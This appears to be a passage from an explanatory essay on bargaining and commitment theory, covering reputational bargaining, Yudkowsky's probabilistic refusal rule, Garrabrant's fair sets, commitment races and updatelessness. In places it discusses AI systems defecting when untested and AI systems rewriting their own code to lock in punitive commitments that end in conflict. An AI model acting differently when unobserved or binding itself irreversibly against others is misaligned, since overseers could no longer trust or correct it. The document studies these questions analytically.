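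Schelling's buyer changes his payoffs. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit considered people who change their dispositions instead, in a world where others can tell what they are disposed to do. A *threat-fulfiller* carries out threats even when doing so is worse for them. In Parfit's example, a threat-fulfiller shares an island with one other person and forces them to work by threatening to set off a bomb that would kill them both. The victim can escape this by becoming a *threat-ignorer*, who ignores threats whatever the consequences, because the threat-fulfiller then has nothing to gain by threatening them.

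It can be in someone's interest to acquire either disposition, but Parfit denied that this makes the resulting acts rational. Suppose the victim has become a threat-ignorer, and the bomb's owner then makes a threat by mistake. Ignoring the threat would get both of them killed. Parfit thought ignoring it would be irrational, even though it had been rational for the victim to become a threat-ignorer. Philosophers such as David Gauthier, who defended choosing by whole policies, have been more willing to call an act rational because the policy behind it is rational. Soares and Fallenstein also want an agent to act as it would have bound itself to act, without having to bind itself first.

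This dispute matters less for the demand game than it may seem. Both sides can agree that an agent would benefit from being known to refuse a demand for 9, or from being known to insist on 9. But neither view settles what two such agents should do when they meet. A threat-ignorer escapes the threats only if the threat-fulfiller notices the change and responds to it. If the threats would continue regardless, becoming a threat-ignorer would be fatal.

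### Imitating the obstinate

A bargainer can get some of the benefit of being stubborn by pretending. According to *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities* (2021), Roger Myerson introduced a model in 1991 in which one side can build a reputation for stubbornness, and Abreu and Gul extended the idea to both sides in *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000). In their model, each bargainer has a small chance of being obstinate, which means never accepting less than a fixed demand. Ordinary bargainers want the best deal they can get, but they can make the same demand and refuse to move. Nobody can tell the two kinds apart until someone gives in, which only an ordinary bargainer would do.

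Suppose A and B are dividing 10 units, and demand *a* and *b*, which add up to more than 10. If B gives in, A gets *a*. If A gives in, A gets 10 − *b*. Both dislike delay, so each discounts future payoffs at some rate per day. An ordinary A is willing to wait a little longer only if the chance that B will give in makes up for the delay:

B's concession rate × (*a* + *b* − 10) = A's discount rate × (10 − *b*)

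The left side is the chance per day that B gives in, multiplied by what A would gain from it. The right side is what A loses each day by not taking the 10 − *b* already on offer. Rearranging gives

B's concession rate = A's discount rate × (10 − *b*) / (*a* + *b* − 10)

and A's concession rate follows in the same way, with the roles swapped.

Suppose both bargainers demand 6, discount at 1% a day, and each have a 1% chance of being obstinate. Each then gives in at a rate of 1% × 4/2 = 2% a day. While neither gives in, the probability each assigns to the other being obstinate grows from 1% by 2% a day, reaching 100% after about 230 days. By then every ordinary bargainer has given in, and any two who are still holding out will never agree. An ordinary bargainer expects only 4, the same as from giving in on the first day, whereas an immediate even split would have given each of them 5.

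Patience strongly affects the result. If B discounts at 2% a day and everything else is unchanged, A has to give in at a rate of 4% a day to keep an ordinary B willing to wait. B would then become certain that A is obstinate after 115 days, while A would still need 230 days to become certain about B. But both have to become certain at the same time, because an ordinary B who was certain that A would never give in would give in at once. B therefore gives in at the start with probability 90%. If B doesn't, the chance that B is obstinate jumps from 1% to 10%, which is high enough for A to become certain about B by day 115 as well. A expects 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.8, and an ordinary B expects 4.

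If only one bargainer in 10,000 is obstinate, B gives in immediately with probability 99%. Abreu and Gul show more generally that delay and waste disappear as obstinate bargainers become rare. If there is also a wide enough range of obstinate demands to imitate, the players' shares become inversely proportional to their discount rates. A would get about 6.7 and B about 3.3, while two equally patient players would get 5 each. The order and timing of offers don't matter, provided that both players can make them often.

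In this model, a very small chance of stubbornness can decide the whole division, but it doesn't favour greedy demands. Suppose two equally patient players demand 9 and 5, and again 1% of the people who make each demand are stubborn. Under the formula, the 9-demander's concession rate is one fifth of the 5-demander's, because someone facing a demand for 9 gains only 1 by giving in and so loses little by waiting. The 9-demander's reputation therefore grows five times more slowly, and the 9-demander gives in at the start about 97.5% of the time.

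If 80% of the people who demand 9 really are obstinate, however, the 5-demander gives in at the start about 97% of the time. The advantage shifts to the 9-demander when about 40% of 9-demanders are obstinate. Slepnev's game is the extreme case, because the predictor knows for certain that the person will write 9. A demand of 9 is strongest when the other side is nearly sure that it is genuine. Imitation weakens it, because each ordinary bargainer who starts demanding 9 makes it a little less likely that the next person to demand 9 means it.

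In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested the model in the laboratory and introduced obstinate types into the bargaining. Their subjects imitated those types, as the theory predicts. The researchers also found evidence that some people, who look a lot like yielders, opened with low demands that accommodated aggressive ones.

Giving in can also weaken a bargainer in other negotiations. In *Reputational Spillovers* (2026), one player bargains with two others at once, and each of the two can see what happens in the other negotiation. If the player in the middle gives in to one, the other learns that this player is not obstinate. In the two-player model, a bargainer known not to be obstinate gives in immediately to anyone who might still be. Conceding a small dispute can therefore mean losing a larger one, so the player in the middle has a reason to hold out longer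 than the small dispute alone would justify.

### When it helps to look

Prediction can sometimes help in bargaining. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, studied games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and learn what it will do. In their main example, Alice must decide whether to trust an AI system from a company called Bobble to manage her $100,000. If the system cooperates, it earns $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split evenly. If Bobble has told it to defect, Bobble takes all $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects Bobble to defect, so she walks away.

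Now suppose that Alice can spend $7,000 to run the system in a sandbox first, and that the system can't react to being tested. She will go ahead after a test only if the system cooperates. One equilibrium is as bad as before, with Bobble likely to defect and Alice walking away without testing. In the other, Bobble defects with some probability *d*, and Alice sometimes tests and sometimes trusts blindly. She will mix only if the two options are worth the same to her. In thousands of dollars,

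25(1 − *d*) − 100*d* = 25(1 − *d*) − 7

so *d* is 7%. Bobble must be indifferent too. Cooperating earns it 25, and defecting earns it 150 whenever Alice trusts blindly, so she does that one time in six and tests the other five. On average Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble $25,000, compared with nothing for either if she walks away.

If the test cost only $1,000, Alice would still run it five times in six, because her testing rate has to keep Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and Bobble's payoffs haven't changed. Bobble would defect 1% of the time instead of 7%, and Alice would gain $23,750. Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation makes both players better off in a broad class of trust games like this one. Bobble wanted Alice to be able to check because it had no other way to convince her.

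A second example from the same paper goes the other way. The row player can simulate the column player, and the row player's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player chooses Left, which gives them a higher payoff whatever the row player does. The row player responds with Down, so the row player gets 2 and the column player gets 1. But if the row player always simulates the column player, the column player can choose Right, knowing that the row player will see this and respond with Up. The row player then gets 1 and the column player gets 2. Simulation leaves the row player worse off because it lets the column player commit to Right, which would otherwise be a bad choice.

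These examples differ in what the simulated player would choose to commit to. Bobble's best commitment is to cooperate, which is also what Alice wants. The column player's best commitment comes at the row player's expense, as does demanding 9 in the demand game. In zero-sum games such as rock-paper-scissors, simulation benefits only the simulator, since a player gains nothing by having its move seen. Simulation can also hurt both players if the simulated player would cooperate only in private.

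The demand game changes when the predictor can choose whether to simulate the person. Kovařík and colleagues show that any equilibrium in which neither player randomises survives when simulation becomes available, unless somebody pays the predictor to simulate. An even split is such an equilibrium. If the predictor will name 5 without simulating, a person who writes 9 gets nothing, so the person writes 5, and the predictor has no reason to simulate. Writing 9 makes sense only if the person is confident that the predictor will simulate, or at least expect a 9, and then give way.

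Kovařík and colleagues assume throughout that a player who has simulated the other always plays a best response to what it saw. They acknowledge that this assumption limits their results and think it would be worth relaxing. In the demand game, the assumption means that every simulator yields. An agent that refused a demand for 9 after seeing it, even if only some of the time, would give the person a reason to demand less.

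## Refusing unfair divisions while still making deals

A player who refuses anything below an even split gives others no reason to demand more than half. But people who bargain in good faith often disagree about what is fair. If you think a fair division of 10 is 5 each, and the other side thinks it is 5.01 for them and 4.99 for you, refusing leaves you both with nothing.

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky proposed that a bargainer accept less than its fair share only if the other side also gets less than it would under the fair deal.

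In his four-round Prisoner's Dilemma, you think 12 points each is fair, and you both get 8 if you can't agree. Suppose the other player honestly believes that 11 for you and 13 for them is fair. You refuse that split, because accepting it would reward people for bending their idea of fairness in their own favour. But you can accept 10 for you and 11 for them. You both do better than 8, and the other player gets one point less than the 12 they could have had by agreeing with you. They can accept it for the same reason, since you get 10 instead of the 11 they think you deserve.

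To find such a deal, each side lists outcomes, starting with the one it considers fair and getting worse for both players at each step. Yudkowsky's example starts at 100 each, then goes to 98 for you and 99 for the other player, then to 96 and 98. Unless one side's view of fairness is badly skewed, the two lists should meet somewhere. Neither side should soften its list for an opponent who claims an unusual view of fairness, because that would reward the claim. Each side also has to consider what the other can get elsewhere. Selling a greedy buyer half as many paperclips at an unfairly low price won't deter them if they can get the other half next door on the same terms.

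### Refusing just often enough

In the demand game, every full division that gives you less than 5 gives the other player more than 5. To follow the rule, you need a way to destroy part of the 10, such as refusing at random. A reader suggested this idea under Yudkowsky's original post. *Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) works out a version for the game of that name, where refusing the proposer's offer leaves both players with nothing.

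Let *f* be what you consider the other side's fair share, *d* what it demands, and *p* the probability that you accept. The demander gets *pd* on average, and could have had *f* by asking for its fair share. Demanding more therefore doesn't pay as long as

*pd* < *f*, or *p* < *f*/*d*

Yudkowsky suggests *p* = (*f*/*d*)^1.01. The exponent keeps *p* slightly below *f*/*d*, so a demander loses a little more with each step above the fair share. With a fair share of 5, the results are as follows:

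| Demand | Chance that you accept | Demander's average | Your average | Cost to you of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 83% | 4.99 | 3.33 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 71% | 4.98 | 2.14 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 62% | 4.98 | 1.24 | 0.76 |
| 9 | 55% | 4.97 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The last column compares your average with what you would get by always accepting. You lose more by refusing against a demand for 6 than against a demand for 9, because a demand for 9 leaves you only 1 to lose. The rule doesn't compensate you for meeting a greedy opponent. Someone who demands 9 still gets about nine times as much as you, but slightly less than they would have by asking for 5.

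The predictor in Slepnev's game could use the same rule. When it foresaw a 9, it would write 1 about 55% of the time and 5 otherwise. A person who knew this would write 5, but someone who wrote 9 because of hearsay would still write 9. Against that person, the predictor would lose 0.45 on average by refusing.

Simpler rules also make greedy demands unprofitable. A reader of Samin's *How to Give in to Threats (without incentivizing them)* (2024) proposed accepting each offer with a probability equal to the fraction of the money offered. A proposer then does best by offering half. But you would accept an offer of 4 out of 10 only 40% of the time and an offer of 1 only 10% of the time. You would be refusing more often than necessary, because you can accept with a probability of up to *f*/*d* without making the demand profitable.

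The formula changes if the other side gets some amount *b* when you refuse. The condition becomes

*p* < (*f* − *b*) / (*d* − *b*)

In the four-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the other player gets 8 without a deal (*b*), the fair share is 12 (*f*), and the other player wants 13, so you can accept just under four times in five. You would average about 10.4 and the other player about 12. The better the other player's alternative to a deal, the more often you have to refuse.

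If failure would be a disaster for the other side, you rarely have to refuse. Samin gives the example of a game of Chicken in which each driver loses 100 in a crash. If only one driver swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. He takes 2 each as the fair payoff, which the drivers can average by tossing a coin to decide who swerves. Under the formula, you can swerve just under 102 times in 105, or about 97% of the time, against a driver who has committed to going straight. The rare crashes keep that driver's average just below the fair payoff of 2, so the commitment brings no gain, but they also lower your own average to about −4, compared with −1 if you always swerved.

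### 9-bots in a population that refuses

In a population of yielders, 9-bots spread until they make up 80% of it. Suppose instead that everyone names 5 with each other and gives in to a 9 with probability 0.55. If a fraction *x* of the population are 9-bots, the average payoffs are

rule-follower: 5(1 − *x*) + 0.55*x*

9-bot: 9 × 0.55 × (1 − *x*) = 4.95(1 − *x*)

The rule-follower does better at every value of *x*, so 9-bots can't gain a foothold however many arrive.

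The margin is very thin, though, and a few yielders are enough to remove it. If a fraction *y* of the population always gives in, the first 9-bots to arrive average 9*y* + 4.95(1 − *y*), while everyone else averages about 5. The 9-bots come out ahead once *y* is above 1/81, or just over 1%. When everyone else flatly refused, the threshold was 5/9. The more yielders there are, the more often the rest have to refuse. If 10% always give in, the rest can accept a demand for 9 only about half the time, and if 25% do, only about 41% of the time.

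Yudkowsky uses this point to explain why people reject low offers more often than his formula does. In one study he cites, people accepted an offer of $4 out of $10 79% of the time, $3 45% of the time, and $1 only 20% of the time. A proposer who offered $5 averaged $4.80, and one who offered $1 averaged $1.80. Such frequent refusals make sense if some people, whom he calls doves, readily accept low offers. Suppose you accept $3 with probability 70%, and doves accept it with probability 90%. Offering you $3 is then worth $4.90 to a proposer who knows who you are. But offering $3 to a stranger is worth more than $5 if more than one person in 14 is a dove.

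That is a guess about why people refuse, and spite or pride would produce similar numbers. Yudkowsky has better evidence from an experiment where the proposer couldn't offer more than $2. People accepted $2 far more often then, which is hard to explain if they simply dislike unequal outcomes. It fits the idea that people refuse low offers partly to discourage them, since refusing can't lead to higher offers when the proposer is unable to make them.

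### Stones, boulders and second offers

Yudkowsky would apply the rule even to a robot that can't respond to it, provided that you think somebody designed the robot. If it accepts only an offer of 9 out of 10, he says you should offer it 9 at most 55% of the time. But he says you shouldn't refuse to harvest a field because it yields an "unfair" amount of grain. Samin would apply the rule even to a stone with "Threat" written on it, because people who give in to such stones will have more of them thrown at them.

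A reader objected that a driver should obviously swerve to avoid a boulder rolling towards the car, so agents would have an incentive to pass themselves off as boulders. Samin replied that you swerve for a boulder that started rolling naturally, but not for one that somebody sent, or turned into, because they expected you to swerve. Another reader added that an agent who becomes a rock for one encounter and collects the proceeds afterwards is still an agent. These replies are reasonable if you know where the boulder came from. Otherwise, you have to weigh the chance that somebody is behind it, and a clever opponent will try to make that chance look small.

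Some demands sound like threats but aren't. A bank that says it will repossess your house if you stop paying your mortgage would do so even if it hadn't warned you, because it wants its money back. Refusing to pay won't discourage it. Samin agrees that the rule applies only when the other side is making the threat to change what you do, and carrying it out would go against its own interests.

The rule also assumes a single offer. If the other side can try again after a refusal, it can open with an insulting offer and improve it a little each time, and you will probably accept one before the offers become fair. Suppose you consider only fair offers after your first refusal. The other side can then start by demanding 9, which you accept about half the time, and propose an even split if you refuse. The other side averages 7 and you average 3.

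Samin proposes rejecting every opening offer, explaining the policy, and using the dice only on an offer that the other side can't follow with another. This works if you can tell which offer is final. But people also come back with better offers for honest reasons, such as having tried their alternative and found it worse than they expected. As one reader pointed out, a policy of never reopening talks would lose those deals, and it is hard to make an exception for honest bargainers that dishonest ones can't use.

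### Giving each side what the other thinks it deserves

Stuart Armstrong suggested a less wasteful method in the discussion of Yudkowsky's 2013 rule. Each player names a fair division, and each gets the amount that the *other* player's division assigns to it. If you name 5 each, and the other player names 6 for itself and 4 for you, you get 4, the other player gets 5, and one unit goes to waste. Under Yudkowsky's probabilistic rule, a demand for 6 leaves you with 3.33 on average and the other player with 4.99, so Armstrong's method is better for both of you.

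It also gives neither player a reason to exaggerate their claim, because each player's claim determines only what the other player gets.

For the same reason, a player loses nothing by hurting you. One reader imagined "pirates", agents who maximise their own payoff but, when two options give them the same payoff, choose the one that is worse for the other side. A pirate would demand 10 for itself and leave 0 for you. It would still get the 5 that you think it deserves, and you would get nothing. Ordinary players could threaten to do the same, since they would lose nothing by carrying out the threat. Yudkowsky's rule stops pirates by making the demander lose at least a little with every step away from fairness.

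But a tiny penalty won't stop someone who enjoys hurting you. With the exponent of 1.01, if the demander asks for 6 instead of 5, they lose about 0.01 on average and you lose 1.67. Someone willing to pay a cent to take a dollar from you would still do it. With an exponent of 2, you would accept a demand for 6 only 69% of the time, so the demander would lose 0.83 on average and you would lose 2.22. That deters much more spite, but it also wastes more when the other side has made an honest mistake. The same reader described the penalties as training wheels, which players could reduce towards zero as they came to trust each other's way of deciding, bringing the outcome closer to Armstrong's.

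Another reader proposed giving the wasted amount to a third party so that nothing is lost overall. But the third party would then have a reason to bribe one of the bargainers to disagree, and the idea fails if everyone affected has to be part of the deal.

### Fair sets

Garrabrant (2017) formalized Yudkowsky's idea in *Cooperative Oracles*. (Garrabrant credits the series to joint work with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon.) Each player has a *fair set*, the set of outcomes in which that player does not feel exploited. The players choose an outcome that is Pareto optimal among the outcomes in everyone's fair set. The introduction to *Cooperative Oracles* says this approach is attractive because each player specifies its own standard of fairness, so the group does not have to work out a fair division together.

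Garrabrant ensures that the players' fair sets overlap by restricting what a fair set can be. Your fair set consists of the outcomes in which your move is an acceptable response to everyone else's, meaning one with which you would not feel exploited. You must have at least one acceptable response to anything the other players might do. Any mixture of two acceptable responses must also be acceptable, and the acceptable responses can't change abruptly as the other players' behaviour changes.

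The last step uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Any combination of moves can be changed by replacing each player's move with one of that player's acceptable responses to the others. Under these conditions, the theorem guarantees that some combination is among its own replacements, which means that every player's move is already acceptable to that player. This can be drawn in a square when there are two players who each choose one probability and have exactly one acceptable response to each choice by the other. One player's responses form a curve from the left side to the right, and the other's form a curve from bottom to top, so the curves have to cross.

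Garrabrant's first example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which player 1 cooperates with probability *p* and player 2 with probability *q*. The *Cooperative Oracles* series gives the payoffs as

*U*₁ = 2*q* − *p* and *U*₂ = 2*p* − *q*

Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Each player feels exploited if the other gets more. Let *p* and *q* be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 cooperate. Player 1 gets at least as much as player 2 when *p* ≤ *q*, so player 1's fair set is *p* ≤ *q*, and player 2's is *q* ≤ *p*. The sets overlap where *p* = *q*. Each player then gets *p*, so the best outcome in the overlap is for both to cooperate with certainty.

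In the second example, each player thinks it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. Player 1 therefore wants 1.1 for itself and 0.8 for player 2. For every unit by which it falls short of 1.1, it insists that player 2 get 0.1 less than 0.8:

*U*₂ ≤ 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − *U*₁)

Substituting the payoffs and rearranging gives *p* ≤ (0.69 + 1.2*q*)/2.1. Player 2's condition is the same with *p* and *q* swapped. The best outcome that satisfies both has *p* = *q*, so 0.9*p* = 0.69 and *p* = 23/30, or about 0.77. Each player gets about 0.77, which is less than the 1 that two players with equal standards would get but more than the 0 from mutual defection.

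If only one player makes the greedy claim and the other uses the standard from the first example, the best outcome in the overlap is again 0.77 each. The greedy player loses 0.23 by claiming too much, as Yudkowsky's rule requires, but its opponent loses the same amount.

The third example pairs a player from the first example with CooperateBot. CooperateBot's fair set contains every outcome in which it cooperates, so *q* is 1 and player 1 can choose any *p*. If player 1 always cooperates, both get 1. If it always defects, it gets 2 and CooperateBot gets −1. Every choice in between is Pareto optimal, so the theory doesn't determine which one player 1 should make. Garrabrant points out that agents "may find it perfectly fair to exploit others", since a fair set describes only when its owner feels exploited.

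Yudkowsky's rule has the same gap. His responder accepts any offer at or above its own fair share, so the rule lets it take 9 from a player who always names 1. Someone who wants to spare such players must add a separate preference, for example by narrowing player 1's fair set to the outcomes where *p* = *q*.

Choosing a Pareto optimal outcome is a problem when there are bystanders. A follow-up in the *Cooperative Oracles* series adds a third player who has no moves and wants the other two to do badly. Any outcome that is better for one player is then worse for another, so every outcome is Pareto optimal and the two players from the first example could defect on each other.

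### Shaping the other side's incentives one level up

In *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an employee of a financial technology company describes using the probabilistic rule at work. Before a performance review, the employee told their boss how likely they were to stay: 100% with the top rating, 90% with an average one, 70% with a poor one, and 50% if put on an improvement plan. The rating was average, so the employee rolled a ten-sided die, got a 6, and stayed. One reader warned that doing this in most other jobs would permanently damage trust.

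Another reader asked what stopped people from publishing a greedier schedule. If you announce that you will accept each offer with probability equal to the square of your share, the proposer's best reply is to offer you two thirds. You would refuse so many of those offers that you would average only about 3 out of 10. But if you announce a simpler schedule, accepting 9 and refusing anything less, any proposer who plays a best response will offer you 9.

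The same objection applies when both sides follow Yudkowsky's formula. Suppose you think 5 each is fair, and the other player thinks 6 for them and 4 for you is fair. You accept their demand for 6 just under five times in six, so they average just under 5 and would do better to ask for 5. They accept your demand for 5 just under four times in five, so you average just under 4 and would do no worse by asking for 4. Each player's policy gives the other a reason to adopt that player's idea of fairness, and the formula doesn't determine whose idea should prevail.

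In an online discussion with Yudkowsky, a critic argued that the rule is appealing if you expect the other player to respond to your policy, but that the other player can instead check which notion of fairness you use and punish you according to how far it is from theirs. If you expect this, responding to their policy looks more attractive. Whether to shape the other player's policy or respond to it then depends on what each side believes about the other before they meet.

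Yudkowsky replied that he didn't expect sufficiently smart agents to play a game in which each picks a level of sophistication and the higher one gets $9. He expected them to play in a way that gave opponents no incentive to be more sophisticated. Against someone foolish enough to play the game of levels, he would refuse anything less than $9, whatever level they chose. The critic answered that by refusing, Yudkowsky would also lose the $1 he could have had. A more serious objection is that the wish to avoid rewarding sophistication is itself an idea of fairness, and an agent that started out believing that most others would give way to it might never adopt that idea.

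The critic seems to have the stronger argument. Yudkowsky describes how he thinks smart agents would behave, but that doesn't give an agent with different starting beliefs a reason to behave that way. In *Ultimatum Game* he acknowledges that nobody had derived such a solution from scratch in any formal decision theory. A reader of Samin made a similar point about threats, arguing that the target and the threatener each have a reason to adopt a policy that ignores the other's. Something like the targets' ability to cooperate with each other might break the tie in their favour, but other tie-breakers could favour the threateners.

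The rule does keep losses small when honest disagreements are small. If the other player wants 5.10 instead of 5, you refuse about 2% of the time, and the two of you lose about 0.2 between you on average. If they demand 9, you lose 4.5 between you. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) describes a research programme on safe Pareto improvements, which instead tries to reduce the losses from clashes without needing the sides to share an idea of fairness.

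### Lying about what you want

Yudkowsky devised the probabilistic rule in response to Armstrong's proof that any bargaining method that always picks a Pareto optimal outcome will, in some situations, reward a player for misreporting its preferences. In a follow-up, *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (2013), Armstrong asked how much a liar could gain.

Under several well-known bargaining methods, a player can get almost everything by lying about its preferences. The Nash bargaining solution, for example, picks the deal with the highest product of the two players' gains over having no deal. If the available deals give players 1 and 2 gains of 5 and 5, 8 and 2, or 2 and 8, the products are 25, 16 and 16, so the method picks the even deal. But if player 1 falsely claims that it would much rather walk away than accept the first or third deal, only the second appears to benefit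 both sides, so the method picks it and player 1 gets 8. A liar who knows everyone's preferences can force any deal that both sides prefer to no deal. If player 2 also lies, to force the third deal, no deal appears acceptable to both players, and both get nothing.

The probabilistic rule gives up the guarantee of a Pareto optimal outcome, and in return nobody gains by *claiming* that a larger share is fair. But you can use the rule only if you know what the demand is worth to the other side, and people lie about that too. Suppose a car is worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the only buyer in town. If they split the $3,000 gain evenly, the price is $6,500. The buyer claims that the car is worth only $6,000 to him and offers $5,500. A seller who believes him sees an even split of a $1,000 gain and accepts with certainty, and the buyer gets $2,500 of the $3,000.

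A seller who knew what the car was worth to the buyer would see that he was demanding $2,500 when his fair share was $1,500, and would accept just under 60% of the time. But if she treats every $5,500 offer that way, she will also turn away about 40% of the buyers for whom the car really is worth only $6,000.

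## Committing before the other side does

A policy of refusing greedy demands deters people only if they learn about it before they fix their demands. Likewise, a greedy demand works only on someone who hasn't already committed to refusing it. Both sides therefore have a reason to commit early. In 2019, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described what can happen when everyone tries to do this, and called it a *commitment race*.

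Kokotajlo was describing agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how those consequences came about. If someone has already committed to a threat, such an agent gives in whenever it expects resisting to turn out worse, much like a yielder, so Kokotajlo calls these agents cowards. He also calls them bullies, because the same reasoning leads them to threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. In a game of Chicken, such a driver swerves if the other driver has already thrown out the steering wheel, and throws out their own if they can do it first.

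An agent commits first if it settles its own choice before it learns about the other's, even if it does so later in time. It can therefore lose the chance to commit first just by thinking about its opponent for too long.

Suppose you can either commit to naming 9 in the demand game now, or wait and see what the other side does. Let *r* be the chance that the other side commits to 9 without having seen your commitment. If you commit, you get 9 unless the two commitments clash. If you wait, you get 1 when the other side has committed, and 5 when it has waited too. Your average payoffs are

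commit: 9(1 − *r*)

wait: *r* + 5(1 − *r*) = 5 − 4*r*

Committing is better when *r* is below 80%, which is also the share of 9-bots that the population in Davis's fable settles at. If you think *r* is 50%, you expect 4.5 from committing and 3 from waiting. But the other side may make the same calculation, and then you both commit and get nothing.

### Committing before thinking

Kokotajlo worries most that agents will commit before they understand what they are committing to. In his example, two AI systems think about game theory for a little while, then rewrite themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into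 all-out war.

These two standards can easily conflict. Suppose two players are dividing 10 units, but player 2 has no use for more than 5. The Nash solution, which maximises the product of their gains, gives them 5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the units in proportion to the most each player could gain, which is 10 for player 1 and 5 for player 2, so player 1 gets about 6.67 and player 2 about 3.33. If player 1 has bound itself to the second standard and player 2 to the first, their demands add up to about 11.67, or 1.67 more than is available. Each regards the other as a bully, and they fight over the difference.

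Kokotajlo argues that agents in a race commit sooner than they otherwise would, when they know less, so even a clever agent may not see this coming and choose a better commitment. They would all be better off if everyone learned more first, but each one gains by committing a little earlier than the rest. One reader had seen something similar in groups of people that permanently stopped cooperating with each other because they followed slightly different principles.

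People have some protection because they find it hard to bind themselves. Kokotajlo describes a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Things could have gone badly if she had been able to commit to the threat. An AI system that can rewrite its own code might have that ability.

A more careful agent might commit to demanding 6 out of 10 unless it finds that the other side has made an incompatible commitment. But the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, points out that anyone who knows about this exception can exploit it by making a high demand. The agent may therefore prefer to make its demand unconditional. If neither side can immediately verify what the other has done, both can end up committed to demanding 6.

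### Refusing to look

Schelling's buyer gains nothing from his bet unless the seller learns about it, so you might protect yourself from other people's commitments by refusing to observe them. One of Kokotajlo's readers suggested that a driver in Chicken could wear a blindfold. If the other driver knows about the blindfold, he gains nothing by throwing out his steering wheel. The blindfolded driver could also carry a laser scanner that beeps when the other car swerves. If both drivers did this, they would be back in the original game, and neither would have a reason to throw out the wheel.

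Kokotajlo replied that putting on a blindfold is a kind of commitment. The blindfolded driver has to act on whatever they believed beforehand, and hopes the other driver will notice and adjust. In the demand game, someone who names 5 without looking gives an observant opponent a reason to name 5 too. But they get nothing against a 9-bot, or against an opponent who settled on 9 without checking whether anyone was looking. Two blindfolded drivers can also crash because each expected the other to swerve.

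Refusing to look has another drawback when the other side wants you to look. In the trust game that Kovařík and colleagues describe, Alice would have walked away from a profitable deal if she had been unable to test Bobble's system.

### Why updatelessness doesn't end the race

An updateless agent seems to have no need to race to commit first, because whatever it learns, it does what it would have committed to do beforehand. The usual illustration is a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, a stranger asks you for $100. If it lands tails, the stranger pays you $1,000, but only if they predict that you would have paid on heads. Once you have seen heads, paying loses you $100, but before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average, so an updateless agent pays even after seeing heads.

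An agent's *prior* is what it believes before it learns anything, and updatelessness means following the policy that is best according to the prior. In the demand game, this policy depends on whom the agent expected to meet. Suppose the agent believes the other side is a "reader" with probability *s* and a 9-bot otherwise. A reader learns the agent's policy and plays a best response to it.

| Your policy | Payoff against a reader | Payoff against a 9-bot | Average |
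|---|---|---|---|
| Always name 9 | 9 | 0 | 9*s* |
| Always name 5 | 5 | 0 | 5*s* |
| Name 1 to a 9, and 5 otherwise | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Always naming 9 is the best of these policies if *s* is above 1/9. An agent that puts *s* at one half therefore settles on 9 and expects to average 4.5. If it meets another updateless agent with the same prior, both name 9 and both get nothing. Neither will give in when it discovers the other's policy, because the policy that looked best beforehand did not include giving in to a 9. If one of them had put *s* at 5%, it would have settled on giving in, and would have received 1 of the 10 units while the other received 9. Under a prior in which most opponents refuse a 9 but agree to an even split, naming 5 would have been best.

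If you could tell readers from genuine 9-bots, you could do better by naming 9 to readers and 1 to 9-bots. But a reader that learned about this policy would have an incentive to pose as a 9-bot.

### Bargaining power against learning

In 2024, Martín Soto argued that this problem is part of a general trade-off. Letting your choice depend on the other side's helps you respond well to what it does, but also gives it power over what you do. In Chicken, a driver who swerves whenever they see the other driver going straight avoids every crash, but anyone who learns about this policy will go straight. A driver who ignores the other's choice keeps their bargaining power but risks a crash.

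The trade-off also applies to thinking about an opponent. Predicting an opponent's behavior is a rough way of simulating it, and even a little thought about its incentives can reveal something that makes an agent want to give in. An agent that understands this may commit after a few seconds' thought to avoid learning something that would weaken its position.

Soto argues that an opponent could still influence you if you learned everything first and then decided which information to use, because that decision would itself depend on the information. If the decision doesn't depend on the information at all, you are following a fixed policy.

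Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never has to avoid information, since it reacts to whatever it learns in the way its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed that such an agent can learn whatever it likes. But it still has to decide, using only its prior, which of its actions should depend on what it learns. Agents with different priors will decide differently, and some of them will clash.

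Soto compares a strongly updateless agent to a gambler who maximises average wealth by staking everything on favourable bets. The gambler wins enormous sums in a few cases and goes broke in most. Agents that keep updating avoid the worst conflicts and so might survive longer, although others may take most of what they have. He allows that the trade-off could be mild in practice if agents find that most facts are safe to learn. But he thinks it less likely than not that superintelligent AI systems would all coordinate easily.

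### Who gets caught in a race

Yudkowsky thinks that commitment races happen only between agents that reason badly when they meet an apparently committed opponent. Under his policy of probabilistic refusal, someone who demands 6 ends up slightly worse off than if they had asked for 5, even if they commit to the 6 earlier. Part of his confidence comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma. He developed timeless decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational players who knew all about each other would be stuck with mutual defection. He recommends the same doubt about any argument that whoever commits first gets $9, especially if the winner is the weaker reasoner. But he concedes that he doesn't know how to resolve a basic structural problem here.

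Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, was less sure that a solution exists. He had thought about the problem on and off since 2009, and believed that everyone else who worked on it had got stuck at roughly the same point. Yudkowsky had explained what he would do in one particular game, but Dai couldn't see how to generalise this into a decision theory. He found it just as plausible that everyone would try to win these races by being as clever as they could, perhaps with some trading and cooperation.

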